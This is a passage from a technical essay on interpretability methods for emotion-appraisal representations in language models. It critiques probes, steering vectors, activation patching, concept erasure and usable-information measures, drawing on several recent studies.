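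Probes for preferences have a similar problem. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B choose between pairs of tasks, turned the choices into a preference score for each task, and fitted ridge probes to predict the scores from the activations. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on this work, points out that if a model likes maths problems, a probe could predict its preferences just by detecting maths. Gilg and colleagues call a feature like this descriptive, and distinguish it from an evaluative feature, which represents how favourable the task is to the model in its current context.

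Gilg and colleagues left each of 14 topics out of the probe's training data in turn and tested the probe on the missing topic. The correlation between predicted and actual preferences fell only from 0.87 to 0.83 for Gemma and from 0.94 to 0.87 for Qwen, so detecting familiar topics can't account for most of the result. They also fitted a probe to the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns text into a vector. In the earlier report, the probe on a small encoder reached a correlation of 0.35 on new topics, against 0.82 for the probe on Gemma's activations. They later used a much larger encoder, and the probes on model activations still did better, by a wider margin on new topics than on familiar ones. They note, however, that the encoder's output may also contain some evaluative information.

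Researchers could group the crowd-enVENT texts by topic, train the probe on some topics and test it on the others. They should report a correlation as well as R², because a new topic may shift all the predictions up or down. If the probe does well on new topics, it is unlikely to be relying on topic averages. It could still be detecting the emotion instead of the appraisal, since joy is pleasant whether it comes from an exam or a birth.

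### Removing the other appraisals

Appraisals are correlated, so a probe for one may partly predict another. If other-agency and pleasantness had a correlation of −0.5, a probe that recovered pleasantness perfectly and nothing else would have an R² of 0.25 on other-agency. Tak and colleagues' six appraisals include two pairs of near-opposites (pleasantness and unpleasantness, predictability and suddenness), so their six similar curves amount to fewer than six independent results.

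To remove the overlap between other-agency and the remaining appraisals, we can partial them out. We predict the other-agency ratings from the ratings for those appraisals, subtract the prediction and fit a probe to what remains. When we test pleasantness, we should leave unpleasantness out of the predictors, because the two are near-opposites and subtracting the prediction could leave little but noise.

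Partialling out pleasantness ratings removes only part of the effect of pleasantness when the ratings are noisy. Suppose other-agency were a copy of the event's true pleasantness, and the ratings added noise with half the variance of true pleasantness. The best prediction of other-agency from the ratings would explain two thirds of its variance. The residual would still depend on true pleasantness, and a probe that recovered only true pleasantness would have an R² of 0.33 on that residual. This would look like a signal specific to other-agency even though none existed. Averaging several readers' pleasantness ratings would reduce the problem.

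Yu and colleagues apply a related correction to the probes' weights. Before using one factor's direction, they subtract most of the part that a combination of the other factors' directions can reproduce. They point out that this removes only the linear overlap those probes captured and doesn't make the factors themselves independent. Tak and colleagues make a similar correction before steering. Neither correction shows how much of a rating a probe could predict after partialling out.

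### Changing the question or the context

If the prompt doesn't ask for an emotion, the model no longer has to prepare an emotion answer at the last token. An appraisal probe that still did well would not depend on that preparation. However, the activation may still encode the emotion, which Maheswaran and Desarkar could predict fairly well without any instruction, so researchers would still need the within-emotion comparison. A lower R² would not show that the original result was spurious, because the model may evaluate the event only when the task requires it.

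A simple way to run this test is to put the question after the event description, so that the activations for the description can't depend on the question. In Tak and colleagues' main prompt, the question comes first, so the emotion task can affect those activations.

Yu and colleagues compared probes at two positions. Their main probes used the position from which the model outputs its final judgement, after it has reasoned through the case in words. They also probed the last token of the prompt, before any of this reasoning, where average accuracy was slightly higher (73.8% compared with 71.1%). The probes could therefore detect the factors before the model had written about them. But the prompt had already asked about responsibility or blame, so the comparison doesn't show what the model would represent without being asked.

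Gilg and colleagues kept the task the same and changed the model's preferences with instructions such as "you adore cheese". They then compared the change in the model's choices with the change in the probe's predictions. For tasks related to the instruction, the two changes had a correlation of about 0.95. The earlier report also used pairs of ten-sentence biographies that differed only in whether one sentence expressed liking or dislike for something. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the matching task had the largest change in predicted preference among 50 tasks.

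The probe's ranking of harmful and harmless tasks reversed when Gemma played an evil character. By default, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than harmless ones. With the evil character, it scored them 1.15 points higher. The text encoder scored harmful tasks lower in both cases, by 3.23 points by default and by 1.01 points with the evil character.

These tests rule out an explanation based only on the fixed content of the task. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude every descriptive feature of the context, since the prompts contain different words. The encoder's predictions did reverse in another test, where an instruction to lie changed the ranking of true and false statements.

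The same approach would suit appraisals. "I dropped my phone and it broke" and "My brother dropped my phone and it broke" should differ greatly in other-agency and much less in pleasantness. For predictability, we could compare "The factory closed, as my manager had predicted" with "The factory closed, although my manager had ruled it out". If the other-agency probe's output differed within the first pair but not the second, and the predictability probe's output differed only within the second, general valence would be an unlikely explanation for either. We would need many different pairs, because a probe could respond to a single phrase such as "ruled it out".

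### Transfer to another dataset

A probe fitted to crowd-enVENT may depend on features of that corpus, such as its short "I felt... when" descriptions or the topics its writers chose. Researchers can test this by applying the same weights to the narratives in CAREBench or the product experiences in PEACE-Reviews. Since the datasets use different items and scales, it makes sense to report the correlation first, then the R² after adjusting only the slope and constant. Refitting all the weights would test whether the new dataset also contains a signal, but not whether it is the same signal the original probe used.

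If the probe transfers to another dataset, its accuracy is unlikely to come from the quirks of one corpus. But joy and pleasantness are linked in most datasets, so a probe that recovers emotion rather than pleasantness would transfer too. A useful test set would weaken this link, for example by including many pleasant and unpleasant surprises.

What else the probe predicts also matters. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference probe separated true statements from false ones by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.3 in Qwen. They take this as evidence for a broad evaluative representation. But for a predictability probe, the same result would be a warning that the probe had picked up something more general than predictability.

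### The checks Tak and colleagues ran

For appraisals, Tak and colleagues report only one of these checks, a held-out test set. They don't report shuffled ratings, a word-count or untrained-model baseline, within-emotion R², partialling out, a prompt without an emotion question, or transfer to another dataset.

Their other checks concern emotion labels. In one control experiment, they kept the format of the prompt but asked for the first word of each text, so the correct answer for "My dog died last week" was "My". When they repeated the activation patching, it worked best around the final layers, rather than the middle layers as it had for emotion. The prompt's format alone therefore does not explain why the middle layers matter for emotion.

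The first-word task is much easier than inferring an emotion because the model only has to copy a word. A question such as "Where did this happen?" would be a closer comparison, since the model often has to infer the answer from the whole description. Neither task would show whether a pleasantness probe detects pleasantness or the emotion label.

They compared the appraisal vectors with the weight vectors for the emotion labels in Llama 3.2 1B and found that the two sets became almost perpendicular by the final layer. This doesn't rule out that the appraisal probes are recovering the emotion, because probes with perpendicular weight vectors can make identical predictions. For example, if two entries of an activation always have the same value, a probe with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1) make the same prediction for every text. The correlation between the probes' predictions on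 test texts would be more informative than the angle between their weights.

Tak and colleagues acknowledge that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions in the model. Anyone who has stored the activations can calculate the within-emotion R², shuffle the ratings and partial out the other appraisals without rerunning the language model. The word-count baseline needs only the texts and ratings.

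## Intervening on appraisal vectors

A probe's score doesn't show whether the language model uses the information the probe finds. One entry of the hidden state could correlate closely with pleasantness without affecting any later layer. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the activation while the model runs and observing the output. Tak and colleagues shifted the hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B along an appraisal vector and recorded which emotion the model then named.

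### From weight vector to steering vector

The simplest intervention would add the pleasantness vector v to the hidden state. But the vectors for different appraisals overlap, so this could also raise or lower the predicted other-agency. Tak and colleagues therefore remove the overlap first. They put the other appraisal vectors into the columns of a matrix V and calculate

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Multiplying v by P gives its projection, the part of v that a combination of the other vectors can reproduce. Subtracting this leaves

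z = v − Pv

They scale z to a length of 1 and add it to the activation x with strength β:

x ← x + β z/‖z‖

A positive β promotes the appraisal and a negative β demotes it.

Suppose the activation has two entries, the pleasantness vector is (0.3, 0.4) and the other-agency vector is (0.5, 0). The projection of the pleasantness vector onto the other-agency vector is (0.3, 0). Subtracting it from the pleasantness vector gives z = (0, 0.4), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to unit length. With β = 2, the intervention adds (0, 2) to the activation. Predicted pleasantness rises by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and predicted other-agency stays the same. Without the projection step, an intervention of the same strength would add (1.2, 1.6), raising predicted pleasantness by 1.0 and predicted other-agency by 0.6.

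The predicted rating rises by β times the length of z, and z is short when two appraisal vectors are nearly parallel or nearly opposite, so the method works poorly in those cases. If we hold unpleasantness fixed instead, with a vector of (−0.3, −0.39), then z has a length of only 0.006. Scaling turns it into (−0.79, 0.61), which points in a quite different direction from the pleasantness vector. Setting β = 2 then raises predicted pleasantness by about 0.01. The formula in the main text removes the projection onto all the other appraisal vectors, but a more general version in the appendix lets researchers choose which appraisals to hold fixed. The paper doesn't list which ones were held fixed in each experiment, and including unpleasantness could make a large difference.

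To change two appraisals at once, Tak and colleagues add or subtract the two appraisal vectors, remove the projection onto the appraisals they want to hold fixed, and scale the result. The vectors keep their original lengths in the sum, so the longer one has more influence.

The projection keeps the other probes' predictions constant only at the intervention layer. Later layers may still respond as if other appraisals had changed.

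### Steering at layer 9

At layer 9, raising pleasantness made the model answer "joy" and "pride" more often, and lowering it made "sadness", "guilt" and "anger" more common. Raising other-agency led to more "anger" answers, while lowering it led to more "guilt". These shifts fit the average ratings for each emotion in crowd-enVENT. Tak and colleagues chart the shifts but don't give the percentages.

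According to the appendix, the combined intervention on other-agency and pleasantness that produced pride and no joy lowered other-agency. The main text is ambiguous about the combined interventions, and its description of this one could suggest that both dimensions went up. The table combines information from the appendix and the chart captions.

| Pleasantness | Second appraisal | Change in the model's answers |
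|---|---|---|
| Up | Other-agency up | More joy |
| Up | Other-agency down | More pride, no joy |
| Down | Other-agency up | More anger |
| Down | Other-agency down | More guilt and fear, no anger |
| Up | Predictability down | From pride to surprise |
| Down | Predictability down | More fear than anger |

The appendix doesn't state whether pleasantness was raised or lowered for the guilt-and-fear result or the last result in the table, but "lowered" is the only reading that makes sense.

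The last result fits appraisal theory better than the human results in Ellsworth and Smith's 1988 experiment, where uncertain situations did not produce the predicted increase in fear. The model may have learned a conventional association between fear and the unexpected that is stronger in writing than in people's reports of their own experience.

However, a model that represented emotions but not appraisals could produce the same four results for pleasantness and other-agency. Suppose the hidden state has one entry each for joy, pride, anger and guilt, equal to 1 for the emotion of the text and 0 otherwise. Suppose pleasantness is always 5 for joy and pride and 1 for anger and guilt, while other-agency is 5 for joy and anger and 1 for pride and guilt. With a constant of 3, the first two rows of weights below predict these ratings exactly.

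| Vector | Joy | Pride | Anger | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Other-agency | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Pleasantness minus other-agency | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

Adding the pleasantness vector promotes joy and pride. Also subtracting the other-agency vector promotes pride alone, as in the experiment. Plausible shifts in the output are therefore weak evidence that the model represents pleasantness separately from the emotions that go with it. A stricter experiment would also remove the appraisal vector's projection onto the emotion vectors and test whether the remainder still steers the model.

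### Why other layers respond differently

Steering in the early layers changed the answers, but often implausibly. With a large β, promoting pleasantness there reduced joy and pride. Tak and colleagues suggest that the middle layers overwrite early changes, but this would explain a missing effect better than a reversed one. They also suggest that the linear structure has not yet formed there. This fits the low R² in these layers, since there is little reason to expect a probe's weights to point towards pleasantness if the probe predicts it badly.

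In the late layers, steering had little effect. Tak and colleagues attribute this to the angle between the appraisal and emotion vectors, which are almost perpendicular by the end. If w is the weight vector for joy and z is perpendicular to it, then

w·(x + βz) = w·x

so the push leaves the probe's score for joy unchanged. The model itself doesn't use the probe's weights to choose a word, though, so the explanation works only if the model's own weights for "joy" are also nearly perpendicular to z.

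Scale could be another reason, because the hidden state tends to grow from layer to layer and the model rescales it before each step that uses it. A push of fixed length β therefore becomes relatively weaker in later layers. Setting β to a fixed percentage of the hidden state's length would remove this difference.

Scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because adding an emotion vector directly did work in the later layers, becoming much more successful after layer 9, especially with a large β. But Tak and colleagues applied this method to three layers at a time, so the comparison with appraisal steering isn't exact.

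### Patching and knockout

The choice of layer 9 was based partly on two kinds of experiment on emotion labels. In activation patching, Tak and colleagues replaced the last token's activation for a target text with the corresponding activation from a source text about a different emotion, such as joy. They counted a patch as successful only if the model then gave the source text's label. The detailed tests on Llama 3.2 1B used 200 pairs of texts.

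Patching the hidden state had no effect in the early layers and worked well from about layer 10 onwards. Success in the last layers is unsurprising, because the final hidden state contains everything the model uses to choose its next word. Patching attention outputs worked best around layers 9 to 11, which is more informative because each output contains only what one layer adds. Patching feed-forward outputs succeeded in slightly later layers. Tak and colleagues infer that attention in these layers collects emotional information from the text and the feed-forward networks then process it.

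In the knockout experiments, they replaced an activation with zeros or with a random vector of the same length:

x ← (‖x‖/‖r‖) r

where r is random. Accuracy fell clearly when they knocked out the attention output of layer 10 alone. Removing attention outputs after that layer made little difference, even when they did so at every token. By then, the last token seems to have received most of the information it needs.

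The single-layer knockouts are the best evidence for a precise location. Most patching experiments replaced three or five consecutive layers at once, so a peak at layer 9 in a five-layer experiment involves layers 7 to 11. Patching one layer at a time was less successful, although the peak was still at layer 10.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, argue that emotional content is spread widely across neurons and layers. They studied larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and averaged activations over all the tokens in a text. Both findings could be right, because many layers may contain emotional information at the tokens of the event description while only a few transfer it to the last token.

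Neither experiment isolates an appraisal, because swapping an entire activation transfers the source's topic, wording and emotion along with its pleasantness. The results support layers 9 to 11 as a sensible place to intervene, but they don't show that the appraisal vectors matter there.

### The angle between appraisals and emotions

Tak and colleagues also compared each appraisal vector v with each emotion vector w by cosine similarity:

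cos(v, w) = v·w/(‖v‖ ‖w‖)

At every layer, they found combinations that made psychological sense. The similarities were strongest in the early layers and fell almost to zero by the last one. They interpret this as evidence that the early layers relate emotions to appraisals in a meaningful structure, and that the two separate from about layer 10 as the network specialises in higher-level tasks. On this reading, appraisals serve as a foundation for emotions.

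The early peak is surprising because appraisals are hardest to predict in these layers. It also conflicts with the suggestion that early steering fails because the linear structure has not yet formed. Another possible explanation is the fitting procedure.

Suppose a layer contains no information about pleasantness or joy. Least squares still produces weights for both, by fitting chance patterns in the training texts. The formula for the joy vector w is the same as for v, except that a label y, which is 1 for joyful texts and 0 for the rest, replaces the rating r. Because joyful events have high pleasantness ratings, the same chance patterns affect both sets of weights. If the correlation between r and y is ρ, the expected value of v·w is ρ times the product of the two vectors' typical lengths. The cosine similarity is therefore roughly

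cos(v, w) ≈ ρ

A correlation of 0.5 between the ratings and the label would give a cosine similarity of about 0.5 between the two probes, even in a layer that contains no relevant information. The same holds for ridge regression if both probes have the same penalty. Emotion classifiers often use a different fitting method, but we expect a similar tendency.

This could also explain part of the later decline. Once the activations identify the emotion almost perfectly, the part of the pleasantness rating that the probe can't predict consists mainly of differences between events with the same emotion, which are uncorrelated with the emotion label. If the probe overfits these differences, the pleasantness vector gains weights that have no systematic relation to the joy vector, and the cosine similarity between the two vectors falls.

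We can test this by fitting the appraisal probe on half the texts and the emotion probe on the other half. The chance patterns in the two halves are independent, so a layer without information should give a cosine similarity near zero. If the early peak remained, it would be much stronger evidence of a real relationship.

### Weights and activation patterns

Even with unlimited data, a weight vector doesn't show how the activation changes with pleasantness. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain this problem in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, using measurements of brain activity. The same mathematics applies to language models.

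In their simplest example, one channel contains a signal s plus a disturbance d, and a second channel contains only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d

The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal s exactly. The two weights are equal in magnitude, even though the second channel contains no information about s and is useful only for cancelling the noise in the first.

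The activation pattern describes the reverse relationship, namely how each channel changes when the signal changes. Haufe and colleagues obtain it by multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the measurements. If s has a variance of 1, d has a variance of 4 and the two are independent, this gives

(5 × 1 − 4 × 1, 4 × 1 − 4 × 1) = (1, 0)

The pattern correctly shows that only the first channel contains the signal. In another example, the weights are proportional to (1, 2) and the pattern to (1, 0), so the second channel, which has no signal, has the larger weight.

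For a least-squares appraisal probe, the pattern is easy to calculate. The equation that determined the weights, Xᵀ(r − Xv) = 0, also implies that

XᵀXv = Xᵀr

The left side is the covariance matrix times the weights, apart from a factor of n, so the pattern points in the direction of Xᵀr, which lists the covariance of each entry with the rating. Researchers can compute this direction without fitting a probe.

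Probes with perpendicular weights can have the same pattern. For example, if two entries of the activation always have the same value, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) on those entries both have the pattern (1, 1). Appraisals and emotions could therefore change the activation in the same way even though their probe weights have near-zero cosine similarity in the final layer. Repeating the comparison with patterns would show whether they do.

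The better direction for steering depends on what the later layers compute. In the example with s and d, a later layer responds most strongly to a push along the weights if it subtracts the second channel from the first, and to a push along the pattern if it uses only the first channel.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of such directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, mainly for truthfulness and sentiment, with yes-or-no labels. The directions ranged from one that corrects for the variation within each class, as a probe does, to the difference between the two classes' average activations, which is the counterpart of the pattern. They matched the directions by side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences.

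For both concepts in all three models, the best direction for prediction differed from the best direction for steering. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference in averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, though the exact optimum varied. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference in averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used to fit the directions matched those used for steering.

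The ridge penalty has a similar role in an appraisal probe. As the penalty grows, the direction of the weights approaches that of Xᵀr, the pattern. The penalty that gives the best held-out R² may therefore be too small to give the best steering vector.

Patterns are also usually more stable. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares directions fitted to different subsets of the same data. For the least similar pair of subsets, the median cosine similarity was 0.82 to 0.84 for probe weights and 0.99 for patterns. But a stable direction can separate the classes poorly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where positive and negative activations overlap considerably along the line between their averages, even though a linear classifier separates them relatively well.

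### Damage to the rest of the output

Tak and colleagues accept only the 13 emotion labels as answers, which can hide damage to the model. If steering made an unrelated word the most likely next word, the highest-scoring emotion label would still count as the answer. Reporting the total probability of the 13 labels before and after steering would reveal such damage, as would measuring how much steering changes the model's predictions on neutral sentences.

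The damage can be serious when the model writes free text. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) steered the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with the weights of probes that distinguish joy from anger, and had it write one sentence on any subject. Three people rated 80 of these sentences from 1 to 10 without knowing what steering had produced them.

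Sentences steered towards joy averaged 7.29 for positive tone, against 1.08 for those steered towards anger, so the vectors clearly had the intended effect. But the anger sentences were much less coherent, scoring 2.43 against 8.45 for joy, so the steering would have looked more successful if only tone had been measured. Only about half the words in the anger sentences were recognisable English, and roughly 40% of these were swear words.

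The damage also varies between models. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models with up to 3 billion parameters, using the difference between their average activations for emotional and neutral text. A separate emotion classifier detected the expected change in 37 of 40 comparisons. But in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a tenfold increase in steering strength raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, from 28.7 to 1,252.9. Gemma 3 1B began to repeat words, such as "contentment contentment". Its perplexity fell because repetition is easy to predict, so low perplexity doesn't guarantee good text.

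Jeong also found that activations can point in similar directions whatever the text is about, a property called anisotropy. The average cosine similarity between activations for unrelated neutral sentences was 0.988 in Gemma 3 1B and 0.686 in Llama 3.2 3B, both instruction-tuned. A similarity of 0.9 in Gemma between two emotion vectors would therefore mean little without this baseline. Subtracting the average activation, as a regression probe does, removes the component that all texts share.

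Steering towards happiness moved the activation along the emotion vector by 4,363 units in this Gemma model and by 23 in Llama. Jeong attributes much of this gap to anisotropy. Scale probably matters too, because the strength of the push was proportional to the length of the activation. In the larger models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the average variance of an entry within a class was about 0.01 for Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 for Gemma. The raw distance moved is therefore a poor way to compare models, and changes in the output are more meaningful.

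### Adding, removing and normal use

The layer 9 experiments support the claim that adding an appraisal vector changes the model's answer. They do not by themselves show that removing the appraisal information would make the model worse at naming emotions, or that the model uses this information when nobody intervenes.

Even the first claim needs a control, because Tak and colleagues don't report steering with random vectors. Without that, we can't tell how often a random vector of the same length would produce a plausible shift. Researchers could repeat the intervention with 100 such vectors and count how many increase joy and pride as much as the pleasantness vector does.

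This random-vector control is fairly easy to pass. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a random vector and any fixed direction is typically about 1/√2,048, or 0.02, so most random vectors will barely affect the emotion scores. A harder control would use probes fitted to ratings shuffled among texts with the same emotion, which preserves only each emotion's average rating. If these vectors steered the model equally well, the original result could be explained without a separate appraisal signal. Matching the vectors by their effect on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker do, would also keep a vector from appearing to steer better only because it disrupts the model more.

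A vector can pass these controls and still change the output through a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the first entry of the hidden state tracks pleasantness but later layers ignore it. The second hardly varies between texts, but later layers would respond strongly if it did. A probe with weights (1, 1) could then predict pleasantness using the first entry and steer the model using the second, even though the information it reads has no effect on the output.

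Concept erasure tests the second claim by changing the activations so that a linear probe can no longer predict the concept. Amnesic probing then runs the rest of the model on the altered activations and measures how much the model's task performance drops. Knocking out the attention output of layer 10 was much cruder, since it removed everything that attention step contributed.

Erasing the probe's weight direction isn't enough. In the example with s + d and d, removing the direction (1, −1) leaves d + s/2 in both entries, and a new probe can still predict s with an R² of 0.06. Removing the pattern (1, 0) leaves 0 and d, which contain nothing about s. In general, let c = Xᵀr be the pattern and subtract the average activation from x. The erasure is then

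x ← x − [(c·x)/(c·c)] c

Afterwards, no entry has any covariance with the rating on the texts used to calculate c, so no linear probe can predict the ratings of those texts better than their mean does. Researchers should confirm this by fitting a new probe and scoring it on other texts. A non-linear probe or later layers of the model might still recover the rating.

If emotion accuracy fell much more than after erasing an unrelated property, such as text length, the model would appear to use something in the erased direction. Since pleasantness and emotion are correlated, erasing one also removes some of the other. The errors would help to interpret the drop, because a model that had lost only pleasantness should confuse pride with guilt more often than with joy. If accuracy did not fall, the model might have recovered the information from the event description in a later layer. The knockout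 results make this less likely for an erasure after layer 10.

For the third claim, researchers could exchange only the appraisal component between two texts. Let x₁ be the hidden state for "I dropped my phone and it broke", x₂ the one for "My brother dropped my phone and it broke", and u a vector of length 1 in the direction of the other-agency pattern. The exchange is

x₁ ← x₁ + [u·(x₂ − x₁)] u

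This changes x₁ only by the real difference between the texts, whereas β can be arbitrarily large. If it moved the answer from guilt to anger about as often as replacing the whole hidden state does, that would be good evidence that the model normally uses this component.

Cause and effect could still be the reverse of what appraisal theory proposes. A model could first classify an event as typical of joy and then compute its pleasantness from that. Tak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also that the relationship may be only a correlation. To test the direction, researchers could remove the joy vector's component along the pleasantness vector, push the hidden state along the remaining vector at layer 8, and measure the pleasantness probe's prediction at layer 10. They could then swap the two vectors' roles and compare the effects.

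## What linear detectability shows about representation

Suppose a probe predicts pleasantness from the layer 10 hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B with a held-out R² of 0.6. It is tempting to conclude that the model represents pleasantness there, but that argument has several steps:

1. A linear probe predicts the pleasantness ratings of new texts from the activation.
2. So the activation contains information about the ratings.
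3. This information concerns pleasantness itself, and not only something that goes with it, such as joy.
4. The model uses the information to produce its answer.
5. The activation stands for the event's pleasantness, so it can be wrong about a particular event.
6. So the model represents pleasantness in this activation.

If a probe reliably predicts ratings better than the mean rating does on texts independent of its training texts, the activations contain information about the ratings. No probe could do this if the two were unrelated. Other evidence is needed to show that the activations represent pleasantness itself, that the model uses this representation, and that the representation can be wrong. Tak and colleagues often use the cautious phrase "linearly detectable", but they also treat a probe's weights as a representation of the appraisal, which assumes these further claims.

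### What an activation can contain

The model computes every activation from the prompt by a fixed procedure. If x is an activation and r is a rating, then

I(x; r) ≤ I(text; r)

where I is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about r from knowing the other variable. This rule is the data processing inequality. If a text leaves open whether the writer expected an accident, no layer can supply the answer. The model's general knowledge helps it to interpret the text, but that knowledge is the same for every text, so it can't make up for a missing fact about one writer.

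Activations may also lose very little information about the text. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue this in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, and Harding (2023) accepts the argument in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. If so, all of a text's activations in any one layer would together contain almost everything the text reveals about pleasantness, as well as the number of times the letter "e" occurs in it. It would therefore be unsurprising to find some information about pleasantness in them.

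The last token in Tak and colleagues' prompts is a partial exception, because its initial vector is the same for every text. A positive R² at layer 10 therefore shows that attention has moved information related to pleasantness to the position where the model produces its answer.

Even so, a system can have high mutual information with a variable without representing it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues this with the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even though the tree doesn't use them to track its age. To represent a variable, a system needs a state whose role in its processing depends on what the state is about.

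### Usable information

R² does measure something that mutual information leaves out, namely how easy the information is to extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the example of encrypted messages. An intercepted message may contain full information about an opponent's plans, yet it is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. They therefore define information relative to a predictive family V, the set of formulas that the observer may use:

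I_V(x → r) = H_V(r) − H_V(r | x)

Here H_V(r | x) is the lowest average log loss that any formula in V can achieve from x. (Log loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to the true rating.) H_V(r) is the lowest log loss without x. If V contains every possible formula, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear formulas that predict a normal distribution with a variance of ½, the log loss is the squared error plus a constant, and

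I_V(x → r) = R² × variance of r

where R² is the score of the best possible linear formula. With a rating variance of 2.5 and an R² of 0.6, the usable information is 1.5.

The earlier example of "I didn't fail" shows the difference between the two measures. Its two entries, for the outcome word and the negation, together determined the pleasantness, which was 1 or 5 with equal probability, so their mutual information with the rating was 1 bit. Their linear usable information was 0. If a later layer stores the product of the two entries, the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the linear usable information rises to the full variance of 4. (The two measures have different scales, so the 4 isn't comparable to the 1 bit.)

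Computation can increase usable information without violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a computed feature creates no new information but can make existing information easier to use. If R², measured with properly tuned probes, rises between two layers, the model's own processing has made the rating easier to predict linearly.

Whether linear detectability helps the model depends on how its later layers use the hidden state. In Llama models, both the attention step and the feed-forward step begin by rescaling the hidden state and multiplying it by fixed matrices, so a linear formula reasonably approximates their first operation. The operations after that are non-linear, and the model may use them to extract information that no linear probe can.

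Usable information is never negative, because V must include formulas that ignore x. A held-out R² can be negative because researchers have to find the formula from a limited number of texts. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error from using a finite sample, but it is too loose to be useful for crowd-enVENT. If we scale the activations to a length of at most 1 and centre the ratings so that they run from −2 to 2, the limit for 2,160 texts is about 1.26 at 90% confidence. This version of the theorem uses a variance of 1 instead of ½, which halves the usable information, so for ratings with a standard deviation of 1.6 the usable information would be at most 1.28 even with a perfect probe. Lowering the limit to 0.1 would take about 340,000 texts, so resampling the test texts is a more practical way to get an interval.

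The same framework can cover the comparison with emotion labels. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, which measures the information about r that is usable in x beyond what another variable provides. For appraisals, we could train one probe to predict them from the emotion labels alone and another to predict them from the labels and the activation together, then compare their errors.

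### How powerful a probe should be

Researchers disagree about whether to restrict probes to simple functions. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio compared probes to thermometers, which suggests that a probe's score describes only the model. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on more than their materials. A powerful probe can learn the task itself and score well even when the model has done little of the computation the task requires.

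Hewitt and Liang's remedy is selectivity, which they define as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on a control task. Linear probes were more selective than neural networks at similar accuracy when labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Neural networks were more accurate at predicting grammatical links between words, and Hewitt and Liang could make them more selective with a fairly small loss of accuracy. Their argument therefore supports choosing a probe carefully but doesn't rule out every non-linear probe.

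Pimentel and colleagues instead ask how much information the activation contains about the label. A probe's expected log loss on new texts can't be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know the activation. The initial uncertainty minus this loss is therefore a lower bound on the mutual information. Suppose half of all events are predictable and half are not, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A linear probe with a loss of 0.8 bits gives a lower bound of 0.2 bits, and a neural network with a loss of 0.5 bits gives a lower bound of 0.5 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the neural network's is closer to the true amount, so the neural network is the better probe for this purpose.

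In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) also describes probing as a way to estimate mutual information. But he points out that the score depends on the probe, the data used to fit it, the model and the model's training data. A difference between two scores could come from any of these, so researchers should hold as many constant as they can.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task's random labels must come entirely from the probe. Activations that identify a word make it easier to learn that word's random label, so control accuracy depends partly on the activations. The paper tests a method that obtains the answers by prompting instead of with a separate classifier. On a control task that gave each distinct word a random label, the method reached 74.48% accuracy, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real word classes. That gap would make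 it the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other results suggested the opposite.

For numerical ratings, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), a study of geographical knowledge, offers a related measure. It shuffles the targets ten times and calculates

1 − (error on the real targets)/(average error on the shuffled targets)

With squared errors, this measure equals R² if the shuffled probe does exactly as well as predicting the mean. If the shuffled probe overfits and does worse, the measure exceeds R², a weakness it shares with selectivity.

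A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), interprets high selectivity as evidence that the activations encode the target property. This is too strong for appraisals, because a probe that detected only joy would be highly selective for pleasantness. A control has to preserve the pattern that might otherwise explain the probe's accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses such a control. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another will succeed, and states from early in the model's reasoning succeed more often. The control preserves this pattern by shuffling labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still did better than their controls. The equivalent control for appraisals shuffles the labels within each emotion.

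Much of the disagreement comes from using probes for different purposes, two of which Harding distinguishes. A probe used as a locator shows where information is easy to extract, and keeping it simple helps narrow down the relevant layers. A probe used as a proxy approximates how the rest of the model could extract the information, so its complexity should match what the later layers can do. Tak and colleagues' linear probes are useful locators, but whether they are good proxies depends on what the layers after the probed one compute.

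### Harding's conditions for representation

Harding proposes that part of a model represents a property when it meets three conditions:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property, as a successful probe shows.
- Use: the model uses this information for a task, so reducing it makes the output worse.
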